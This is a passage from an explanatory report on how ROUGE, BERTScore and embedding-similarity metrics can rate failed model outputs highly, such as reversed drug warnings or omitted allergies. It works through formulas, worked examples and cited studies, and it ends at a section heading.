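# When embedding similarity, BERTScore and ROUGE give high scores to failed outputs

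## What do ROUGE, BERTScore and embedding similarity compute?

ROUGE, BERTScore and embedding similarity are automatic metrics that take two pieces of text and return a number for how similar they are. Researchers and companies use these numbers to grade the output of language models, and they often treat a high number as a sign that the output is acceptable.

Grading with these metrics involves up to three texts. The *source* is what the model was given, such as an article to summarise, a letter to translate, or a document from which to answer a question. The *reference* is a text, usually written by a person, that counts as a good output for that source. The *candidate* is the model output being graded. In their usual form, ROUGE and BERTScore compare the candidate with the reference and do not use the source. Embedding similarity can compare the candidate with either the reference or the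 source.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard for judging whether an output is faithful, but describes it as slow, expensive and prone to vary from reader to reader. A formula has none of these drawbacks. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports that its metric processed 192.5 pairs of texts per second on one graphics card, so a translation test of 2,998 sentences took under sixteen seconds.

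That difference in cost largely explains current practice. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43% over the period, while 46% of the 2025 papers used an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade another model's output. ROUGE and BERTScore dominate in summarisation. In a sample of 50 papers, researchers stated which quality a metric was supposed to measure in only 21–36% of mentions.

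### ROUGE: counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for grading summaries. It measures lexical overlap, the share of words or word sequences that two texts have in common. It does this by counting matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words.

For each n-gram *g*, let *c(g)* be the number of times it occurs in the candidate and *r(g)* the number of times it occurs in the reference. Then

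$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_g \min(c(g),\, r(g))}{\sum_g c(g)} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min(c(g),\, r(g))}{\sum_g r(g)}$$

Precision is the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the candidate. Taking the smaller of the two counts stops a candidate from earning extra credit by repeating a word. The two figures combine into F1, their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower one:

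$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is that length divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall is that length divided by the number of words in the reference. *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a widely used package on the public Python code repository PyPI, offers two versions of ROUGE-L. One treats each text as a single string of words. The other works sentence by sentence and pools the matches, so the "ROUGE-L" scores in two papers can come from different calculations.

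An example small enough to do by hand shows what the counting amounts to. Suppose a model has to restate one warning from a drug leaflet, and a pharmacist has written this reference:

> Do not give the drug to patients with kidney disease

Candidate A reads "Give the drug to patients with kidney disease". Candidate B reads "People whose kidneys are failing must never receive this medicine". A competent reader would accept B and reject A, because the leaflet forbids giving the drug to these patients.

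The reference has ten words. Candidate A has eight, all of which occur in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 8/8 = 1.0, its recall is 8/10 = 0.8, and its F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89. For ROUGE-2, all seven pairs of adjacent words in A are among the nine in the reference. For ROUGE-L, A's eight words appear in the same order in both texts. Candidate B also has ten words, none of which are in the reference.

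| Score | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |

B's score of zero is due in small part to exact string matching. The PyPI package has an optional stemmer, which strips plural endings and suffixes such as "-ing" before comparing words. With the stemmer on, "kidneys" matches "kidney" and B's ROUGE-1 rises to 0.1. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, distributes a version of ROUGE that leaves the stemmer off by default. The dangerous sentence scores much higher than B with or without the stemmer.

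The score also depends on the choice between precision, recall and F1. Candidate A's two missing words lower its recall but leave its precision perfect. F1 combines the two, so it falls less than recall does. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, most papers report the F1 scores of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and this convention had no empirical motivation. The DUC summarisation contests used recall from 2005 onwards.

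### Embedding similarity: comparing directions

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text as a point in a space with typically several hundred dimensions. A model called an encoder produces the embedding. It is meant to place texts with similar meanings near each other even when they share no words, which is what candidate B needs.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, set out a standard recipe. The encoder, in their case the language model BERT, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector per token. Averaging those vectors gives a single vector for the whole text. After doing this for both texts, one takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **u** and **v**:

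$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The numerator of cosine similarity is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

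How well cosine similarity tracks meaning depends on how the encoder was trained. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged the outputs of unmodified BERT, the resulting cosines had an average rank correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings across seven test sets. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding that ignores context, gave 0.61. Training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral raised the correlation to 0.75.

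Those tests used ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, of how related two sentences are in meaning. Relatedness is useful for search, but a good correlation with these ratings is weak evidence that a metric can measure whether one sentence could safely replace the other.

The encoder turns each text into a single vector separately, so embedding similarity also never directly compares the words of one text with the words of the other. Encoding texts separately makes the method fast. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about five seconds with separate embeddings, compared with about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair together. But on arguments about a topic absent from the training data, the separate embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.57 for the pairwise method. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to the missing word-by-word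 comparison.

### BERTScore: matching token to token

BERTScore keeps the tokens apart. It uses contextual embeddings, in which the vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, so that "bank" near "river" and "bank" near "loan" get different vectors. The calculation pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the candidate, by cosine, and averages those best similarities to get recall. Doing the same from the candidate's side gives precision. Let the reference have *m* tokens and the candidate *n*. Write **y**ᵢ for the vector of the reference's *i*-th token and **z**ⱼ for the vector of the candidate's *j*-th token, and scale every vector to length 1, so that the dot product equals the cosine. Then

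$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\max_{1 \le j \le n}\,(\mathbf{y}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\max_{1 \le i \le m}\,(\mathbf{y}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j)$$

and F1 combines them as before.

Take the reference "buy foreign cars" and the candidate "imported cars", with similarities invented for the illustration:

| Reference token | "imported" | "cars" |
|---|---|---|
| "buy" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
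| "foreign" | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "cars" | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Recall is the average of the highest number in each row, (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75. Precision is the average of the highest number in each column, (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875. F1 is 0.81. "Foreign" gets most of the credit of a full match with "imported", where ROUGE would give it none. "Buy" has no counterpart but still scores 0.50 with its nearest neighbour, because the formula always uses the best match available, however bad, and allows one candidate token to match several reference tokens.

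Zhang and colleagues add an optional weighting by rarity, reasoning that rare words carry more of a sentence's meaning. A token's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "buy", "foreign" and "cars" had weights of 1, 3 and 2, recall in the example would rise to (0.50 + 2.40 + 1.90) / 6 = 0.80. The weighting helped considerably with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation. It can also discount important words. In a collection of drug warnings, "not" would appear in nearly every reference, so its weight would be close to zero.

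BERTScore can optionally be rescaled, because cosines between contextual embeddings cluster near the top of the scale and even unrelated sentences score high. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and encoder, and used the average score *b* as a baseline. The rescaled score is (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*). In the worked example on the official software page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.90 rescales to about 0.41, less than halfway from unrelated text to a perfect match, so it does not mean that an output is "90% right". Rescaling leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

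The score also depends on the encoder. The PyPI package supports about 130 encoders, and its default for English is not the one its developers recommend. With common encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, the package cuts off text beyond 510 tokens (a few hundred words), so errors after that point don't affect the score.

### What BERTScore fixed, and what it did not

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to fix two faults of n-gram counting. First, n-gram counting misses synonyms. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", the older metrics BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Second, it is insensitive to word order over longer distances, so swapping cause and effect in "A because B" barely lowers the score when A and B are long phrases.

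Swapping words in a sentence to change its meaning tests whether a metric is sensitive to word order. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". ROUGE-1 gives that pair 1.0, ROUGE-2 gives it 0.4 and ROUGE-L gives it 0.67. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each metric separated true paraphrases from false ones using AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a random true paraphrase above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary question pairs, ROUGE-L reached 0.740 and BERTScore's F1 reached 0.761. On swapped pairs, ROUGE-L fell to 0.536, close to chance, and BERTScore fell to 0.685. BERTScore clearly improved on ROUGE-L here, but it still lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance, which the paper describes as a slight drop.

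BERTScore did worse with facts, and according to an appendix to the paper it "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". The researchers ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. One reference described newcomers who struggled to find work because they lacked German, but the candidate translation had them lacking English. It ranked 558th by human ratings and 131st by BERTScore. Another candidate, which moved the closing of a border from Monday to Tuesday, ranked 413th by human ratings and 135th by BERTScore. A third left out "running" where the reference had a car "still running in the driveway", and ranked 299th by human ratings and 49th by BERTScore. BERTScore could also rank a translation too low. One that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in ranked 124th by human ratings and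 551st by BERTScore.

These cases of disagreement were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. A wrong fact doesn't explain every gap in rank either, since the Tuesday sentence is also clumsy English. Still, the cases show that the people who built the metric knew of the problem when they published it.

The same paper also compares BERTScore precision and recall on sentences and short paragraphs that writers had compressed. Recall correlated at 0.64 with human ratings of how well the meaning was preserved, while precision correlated at only 0.36. For ratings of grammar, precision correlated more strongly, at 0.47 compared with 0.29 for recall. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is convenient for ranking systems but unhelpful for finding out what went wrong with a particular text.

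### False passes, and three ways to fail

A *false pass* is an output that scores high enough on a metric to count as acceptable but that a competent reader who has the source would reject. Candidate A is a false pass if a program accepts texts with a ROUGE-1 score above, say, 0.8. Candidate B is an example of the opposite error, in which a good output is rejected. That error wastes effort but doesn't give a nurse a false instruction.

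Outputs can deserve rejection for many reasons. This report is concerned with three.

*Erasure* is the loss of content that the task required the output to keep. Suppose the leaflet reads "Do not give the drug to patients with kidney disease or to children under two", and the output stops after "kidney disease". Everything left in the output is true, but the warning about children under two is missing.

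*Substitution* replaces content from the source with different content. "Do not give the drug to patients with liver disease" is an example. Others are a wrong dose, a wrong name, a reversed claim, and a "must" weakened to a "may".

*Register distortion* is a change in formality, politeness, dialect, tone or expressed certainty that the task does not allow. For example, "No way should anyone with dodgy kidneys get this stuff" preserves the warning but fails as the wording of a formal hospital notice because it is too informal.

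These definitions depend on what the reader is told, and the list of edited words can be a poor guide to that. Candidate A was produced by deleting two words, but it is a substitution because the reader gets the opposite instruction instead of a missing warning. Conversely, replacing "patients with kidney disease" with "certain patients" is an erasure, because the reader learns less but nothing false. The boundary is least clear when an edit changes how certain a claim sounds. Turning "the drug may harm the kidneys" into "the drug harms the kidneys" counts here as register distortion, because the claim is about the same thing and only the writer's confidence in it has changed. Someone could fairly object that a more confident claim is a different claim, but the choice of convention matters less than applying it consistently.

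All three definitions refer to the task, because the same output can fail at one task and succeed at another. Consider a lease under which the tenant may leave after giving 60 days' notice in writing to the landlord's registered office. For someone comparing flats, "you can leave with 60 days' notice" is a fine summary. In a legal translation of the lease, the same sentence would be an erasure because it omits how notice must be given. A tenant who relied on it and gave notice by telephone might owe another two months' rent. The material needed for checking also depends on the task. Malin and colleagues point out that one can check a summary against its source alone, whereas checking the answer to an open question requires a known right answer.

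None of the formulas above has a term for the task. The task affects the score only through the reference, which reflects one writer's decisions about what to keep and how to word it. Another competent writer might have kept the registered office in the summary and dropped something else. *References Matter* (2025), a study of summarisation metrics, found that the scores tend to agree better with human ratings as the number of references grows, as one would expect if a single reference is only one of many good texts. But extra references help only if their writers had the same task in mind. The phrase "poorly kidneys", which is a register distortion on the ward notice, may be right in a version of the leaflet for ten-year-olds.

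## Why can a wrong output score higher than a right one?

In the kidney-disease example, ROUGE ranked the dangerous sentence above the safe one because the safe one shared no words with the reference. Embeddings are meant to fix this and often do, but a metric built on them can still rank a wrong output above a right one for at least four reasons. The metric averages over many words, its scores reflect topic and style as well as meaning, most of its scores fall within a narrow range, and the embeddings themselves are still sensitive to wording.

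### Averaging hides a decisive word

BERTScore's recall is the average of the best matches that the reference tokens find in the candidate. Suppose the reference has 20 tokens, and a wrong candidate copies all of them except the one that matters, such as a dose. The similarities here are illustrative. Nineteen tokens match at 0.98, slightly below 1 because one word in their context has changed. The decisive token matches at 0.75. Recall is then

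$$\frac{19 \times 0.98 + 0.75}{20} = 0.97$$

A faithful paraphrase might use different words throughout, so that every token matches with a similarity of 0.88. Its recall is then 0.88, well below the wrong candidate's.

Scoring the decisive word more harshly would not change the order. Even if its similarity fell to −1, the lowest possible cosine, the wrong candidate's recall would be 0.881, still slightly above the paraphrase's. The penalty also shrinks as texts get longer, although a wrong dose is just as dangerous in a long leaflet as in a short one. When one token's match falls from *s* to *t* in a text of *m* tokens, the average falls by (*s* − *t*)/*m*. With the figures above, that is 0.0115 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.00115 in a text of 200.

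Weighting the tokens could help in principle. The decisive token would need about 15 times the weight of any other token for the wrong candidate's score to drop to 0.88. BERTScore's optional weighting by rarity might give that much weight to an unusual drug name, but not to a common word.

Replacing the average with the lowest match would catch the decisive word in this example. But it would also lower the scores of good paraphrases, since most rewordings contain some harmless word without a close counterpart. The formula can't distinguish important mismatches from harmless ones.

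Sentence embeddings built from token averages have a related problem, but the averaging comes before the comparison. Changing one token in 20 moves the average by a twentieth of the change in that token's vector, plus the effect of any changes in the surrounding tokens' vectors. Small edits therefore tend to change the embedding little, although training can make an encoder react more strongly to particular words.

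### Topic and style can outweigh the difference that matters

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in *The Proxy Presumption* that remains even when an encoder represents the decisive difference well. They write for social scientists who use the cosine between embeddings to measure properties such as novelty or creativity, but their algebra applies to any property.

Split an embedding into two parts. The part **c** represents the property of interest, and the part **z** represents everything else, such as topic, style and length. (This **z** is unrelated to the token vectors in the BERTScore formula.) Call the whole embeddings of two texts **e**₁ and **e**₂. Each part contributes its own dot product, so the cosine is

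$$\frac{\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2 + \mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{z}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_2\rVert} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$$

Two contradictory claims written in the same style, such as that a treatment works and that it does not, can have a high cosine similarity. If their **c** parts have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and they share a **z** part of length 4, the **c** parts contribute −1 to the numerator and the **z** parts contribute 16, so the cosine is (16 − 1)/17 = 0.88.

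If we compare the first claim with a faithful paraphrase in another style, the **c** parts agree and contribute +1, but the **z** parts differ in direction by an angle θ. The cosine is (1 + 16 cos θ)/17. When θ exceeds about 29 degrees, the cosine falls below 0.88 and the contradiction scores higher than the paraphrase.

These lengths are invented, but their proportions are plausible. If an embedding gave equal variance to 17 independent attributes and **c** was one of them, **c** would account for a seventeenth of the average squared length, as it does here.

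Li and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument, adapted from earlier work on representation learning. They argue that an embedding learned without labels cannot be relied on to isolate the property of interest in the first place. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose some process *G* turns a list of hidden values **h** = (*c*, **z**) into a document, and that each hidden value comes independently from the same standard bell curve. The cloud of possible values is then perfectly round, so it looks the same after any rotation *R*.
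2. Rotate the cloud, so that **h**′ = *R***h**, and build a second process *G*′ that undoes the rotation before writing the document. Then *G*′(**h**′) = *G*(**h**).
3. Both models produce the same documents with the same probabilities. Training that depends only on those probabilities therefore has no basis for preferring one to the other.
4. In the rotated model, the first value is a blend of *c* and **z**. Anyone who reads it as *c* is measuring the blend.

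The proof assumes both the round cloud and training that only maximises the likelihood of unlabelled text. The encoders behind similarity scores don't fit these assumptions well. Sentence-BERT, for example, was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and the labels carry information about meaning that plain text lacks. The proof shows that unlabelled text alone doesn't guarantee a clean separation, but a particular trained encoder may still have achieved one.

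The proof is a warning about reading a property off one coordinate of one document, and it has less to do with cosine than it may appear. Rotating a set of vectors preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so the cosine between two whole embeddings does not change. Rotation also destroys no information, because it can be reversed. The 0.88 in the example has a different cause, which Li and colleagues call target mismatch. The property is in **c**, but the formula compares the whole of **e**. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect encoder, and that even if someone isolated **c**, cosine might not be the right function for it.

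Real embeddings aren't spread equally in all directions, and researchers can sometimes exploit that. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of a document's language or source without knowing what that language or source was. One method clustered the embeddings and removed the directions that separated the clusters. On two Swiss collections in German, French and Italian, this worked exactly as well as removal with the true language labels. On US Supreme Court material from three publishers, it left the source easier to recover than removal with labels did (AUROC 0.70 versus 0.62).

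*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that using labels to remove the influence of language and source from embeddings improves search and clustering. So some unwanted influences can be removed, especially when they split a collection into obvious groups. It is harder to see how this would help when a reference and a candidate share a language and a topic but differ over a single obligation.

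### A narrow range leaves little room for meaning

Even unrelated sentences get high raw BERTScores, as the previous section explained. This leaves only a small range of scores to reflect differences in meaning, so an incidental difference in length or wording can be enough to rank a wrong output above a right one. The high floor can't cause this by itself, because it raises both scores.

Research on brain decoding, which aims to reconstruct what people heard from recordings of their brain activity, provides an extreme case. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored a few fixed phrases, unrelated to any recording, as if they were a decoder's output. They also calculated the word error rate, which is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference.

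| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

"The the" scored higher than a real decoder that used brain recordings, for which an earlier study had reported a BERTScore of about 0.84. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different studies, whose settings may differ. Still, a score of 0.84 alone would be weak evidence that a decoder had recovered anything. The researchers suggest that short, common fragments score well because they resemble contexts found throughout ordinary text.

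Rescaling with the previous section's baseline of 0.83 would lower 0.868 to about 0.22 and 0.84 to about 0.06, but "the the" would still score higher.

The narrow range also appears with competent systems. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced Omni-StoryBench, which tests how well AI systems continue children's picture books. For each of 900 page transitions, a system must produce the narration, an illustration and a line of speech for the next page. The researchers scored the narration with unrescaled BERTScore against the real next page and with a panel of three LLM judges.

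| Narration scores across 32 systems | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, multiplied by 10 | 8.02 | 9.08 | 0.153 |
| LLM judges, scale of 1 to 10 | 3.30 | 9.39 | 1.820 |

The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of seven components, including BERTScore, but the components did not influence it equally. BERTScore accounted for 1.6% of the variation in the overall score, compared with 28.8% for the LLM judges of narration. When Hyeon and colleagues dropped BERTScore, no system moved more than two places in the ranking.

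Although BERTScore's range was narrow, its rank correlation with the judges was 0.70, so systems that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The narrow range does mean that the scores can't be taken at face value. A system at 8.0 and a system at 9.1 sound similarly good, but the judges' scores suggest that some of these systems were very far apart.

The judges' scores aren't ground truth either. The reference narrations averaged 107 characters, while several of the strongest systems wrote more than 200. Longer narrations tended to get higher marks from the judges and lower BERTScores. A children's book arguably needs shorter narration, and if so, the lower BERTScores reflected a real fault that the judges didn't mark down.

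### Shared wording still pulls representations together

Moving from words to embeddings reduces the influence of wording but does not remove it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how much remains. Their test uses three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reuses the anchor's words with a different meaning. One set reads:

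- Anchor: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A model passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers ran the test at every layer of several language models, including two that developers had trained specifically to produce embeddings. (A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces its own set of vectors.)

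The two embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, such as "Andrew Durante" for "Justin Fleming", and did relatively well when it changed the main object in a scene. They struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as when open pizza boxes became closed ones or a spoon and a cupcake swapped roles. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training on similar and dissimilar pairs rewards a model for using the easiest clue, and a changed name is usually an easier clue than a changed relation.

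The researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the original words from the vectors at each layer of a model. Recovery was easiest in the early layers and hardest around the middle, yet shared wording caused the most failures in the middle layers. Performance on tests of meaning also tended to stagnate or dip there, and it improved again only in the later layers. Meaning therefore didn't steadily replace wording from layer to layer, and losing information about the exact words evidently isn't enough to produce a good representation of meaning.

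The same paper tests how this affects BERTScore. For each of 500 news articles, an LLM wrote a text that reused as many of the article's words as possible but was about something else. BERTScore rated this off-topic text at least as high as the dataset's own summary in 64% of cases, and its average score was 0.691, compared with 0.649 for the summary. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to one text given another, rated the off-topic text at least as high in 20% of cases.

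The comparison text behind the 64% figure must have been the article itself, since a summary scored against itself would get a perfect 1. BERTScore usually compares a candidate with a reference summary, which contains far fewer words to copy. The LLM also had explicit instructions to exploit the weakness being tested. The result shows that wording can outweigh meaning in BERTScore, but not how often that happens with outputs that weren't designed to fool it.

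### Missing from the embedding, or missing from the cosine?

A wrong output may get a high similarity score because the encoder failed to represent the difference that makes it wrong, or because the embedding contains that difference but the cosine barely reflects it. Rizwan and colleagues' test cannot show which explanation is right, because it measures a distance that ranks pairs exactly as cosine does.

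Researchers usually test whether an embedding contains a piece of information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, embedded film-review sentences with eleven encoders and applied both probes and cosine similarity to the same embeddings. The best probe identified whether a sentence was positive or negative with 91.3% accuracy. But the average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher between sentences of the same sentiment than between sentences of opposite sentiment, depending on the encoder and dataset.

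The explanation closely resembles the mixture calculation. In the four encoders for which the paper gives figures, the direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounted for between 2.4% and 6.7% of the total variance, a range that includes the 5.9% (one seventeenth) given to the property of interest in the invented example above. Moghadasi calls the signal "dilute, not hidden". Bigger encoders did not help. One with 4 billion parameters had the most accurate probe of all, but its margin on the same dataset was just 0.029.

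Moghadasi then trained a small add-on network on 4,000 labelled sentences without changing the encoder, and the margin grew by a factor of 7 to 61. This supports the view that the encoder's output already contained the information. But the compact version of the add-on did much worse on a standard test of general sentence similarity, so it gained sensitivity to sentiment by losing sensitivity to other things.

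The evidence on negation points in a similar direction, though it comes from different models. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of two newspaper headlines about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity. People rated their similarity in meaning at 0.96 out of 1. Most of the general-purpose encoders in the comparison failed to score this pair clearly higher than a pair consisting of the first headline and its negation.

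Yet the embeddings of BERT, an older model, respond strongly to negation. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 entries in these embeddings that changed markedly and consistently when a sentence was negated. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of encoders that match images with captions, found that adding "not" shifted a caption's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. That paper attributes the failure on negation to the similarity comparison rather than to the embeddings.

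In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested more generally whether cosine similarity reflects the information that embeddings share. Using four models from the BERT family, they represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, as the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and as the vector of one random token. If cosine similarity reflects shared information, representations with high cosine similarity should perform well on the same tasks.

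The cosine similarity between two embeddings often didn't match how similarly they performed. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, the average embedding and the special token's embedding were nearly at right angles, with a cosine near 0, but classifiers trained on either one performed about equally well across 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, the two embeddings were very close, but the classifiers' performance differed widely.

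Similar performance could mean that the two representations hold the same information in different forms. To check, Nastase and Merlo trained a system to detect the phrase structure of sentences from one kind of representation and tested it on the others. With ELECTRA, the system also worked on the others, which suggests that the near-perpendicular vectors encoded structure in the same way. With DeBERTa, it failed to detect structure at all. The researchers conclude that linguistic information is encoded in weighted combinations of many vector entries. A probe can learn these weights, but cosine applies the same fixed formula for every property.

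This is good evidence against assuming that a high cosine means shared content and a low one means different content, but it is weaker evidence about embedding similarity as people use it for grading. None of the four models had been trained for sentence similarity, and Reimers and Gurevych showed that such training makes a large difference. The study also compares different kinds of vector for one sentence, while a grader compares the same kind of vector for two sentences. A constant offset between the two kinds could bring the cosine between them closer to zero without changing how either kind ranks pairs of sentences.

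A trained comparison can bring out a difference that an embedding has diluted, such as the one between open and closed boxes, but no formula applied to the embedding can recover a difference it has lost. Repairing a metric this way also requires knowing which difference to look for. Each probe or add-on network above learned from examples of one property that the researcher had chosen in advance, but a model's output can also be wrong in ways that no researcher chose.

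## Do the scores notice when something important is missing?

A summary has to leave things out. An omission is erasure only when the task required the output to keep the missing content. Otherwise it is compression, and good writers compress heavily. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital records with clinicians' summaries of the same stays. The model labeled 63.5% of the sentences as supporting no claim in the summary.

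To tell erasure from compression, we need to know what the output is for. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked AI drafts of their own clinic notes. A draft had an accidental omission if it left out information the physician would have included when writing without the AI. This definition ties erasure to a task, but it also makes the count depend on the reader. In a study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the omissions, and both confirmed only 71.

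### One missing allergy

Suppose the reference is a doctor's 200-word summary of a hospital stay, and it includes the sentence "She is allergic to penicillin." A model's summary is identical except that it lacks this sentence. The next ward will use the summary when prescribing, so the omission is clearly an erasure.

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.987 |
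| ROUGE-2 | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.982 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.987 |
| BERTScore (illustrative) | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The BERTScore row treats each word as one token. It assumes a similarity of 0.99 for each surviving word and a best match of 0.75 elsewhere in the note for each of the five missing words.

Precision is no help here, because it measures only the words that are in the candidate. A candidate consisting of a single sentence copied from the reference would also have a ROUGE-1 precision of 1. (ROUGE-2 precision falls slightly in the table only because the cut creates one new pair of neighbouring words.)

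Recall falls in proportion to the number of missing words, regardless of their importance. Dropping "She enjoys gardening at home" would lower ROUGE-1 recall by 0.025, the same as dropping the allergy. Replacing ten words of the note with harmless synonyms would lower it by 0.05, so a safe summary with ten synonyms would rank below the one that omits the allergy. BERTScore's optional weighting by rarity would increase the penalty for omitting "penicillin", but also for omitting an unusual street name.

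The ranking gets worse if the doctor also left the allergy out of the reference, because ROUGE-1 then gives the safer summary a lower score. The reference now has 195 words, and the summary without the allergy matches it perfectly. The summary that includes the allergy has five extra words, which lower its precision to 0.975 and its F1 to 0.987.

Comparing the summary with the source avoids this dependence on the reference, but the score then doesn't distinguish condensing the record from omitting something important. If the hospital record has 2,000 words, a 200-word summary can have a ROUGE-1 recall of at most 0.10. Omitting the five words about the allergy lowers that maximum to 0.0975, and replacing them with any other five words from the record, however trivial, restores it to 0.10.

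Embedding similarity changes even less. Suppose the encoder averages its token vectors, and let **k** be the average of the 195 tokens that remain and **d** the average of the five that are missing. The embedding of the full note is then

$$0.975\,\mathbf{k} + 0.025\,\mathbf{d}$$

while the embedding of the shortened note is simply **k**. If **k** and **d** have the same length, the cosine between the two embeddings can't fall below 0.9996, whichever way **d** points. Even if **d** were three times as long as **k**, the lowest possible cosine would be 0.997. This calculation ignores the effect of the cut on the vectors of the surrounding words, and an encoder that doesn't take a plain average could react more strongly.

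### Text beyond the encoder's limit

A missing sentence still affects an average, but text beyond the encoder's limit, such as BERTScore's 510 tokens, can't affect the score at all. If the allergy comes after that point in both the reference and the summary, the summary gets exactly the same score as it would if it left the allergy out.

Ordinary clinical notes are long enough for this to happen. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The notes averaged 444 words, or more than 550 tokens at a typical rate of about 1.3 tokens per English word. The end of an average note, where the treatment plan appears in many clinical notes, would therefore go unscored.

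The problem is much more serious when the output is compared with a long source. The hospital records that Lin and colleagues used averaged about 580 sentences. If each sentence has 15 tokens, an encoder with a 510-token limit processes only the first 34 sentences, or about 6% of the record. A high similarity between that record and its summary would be almost no evidence that the summary covers the rest of the stay. Encoding the record in pieces removes the cut-off, but averaging the results would again dilute the effect of a missing sentence.

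### High precision, low coverage

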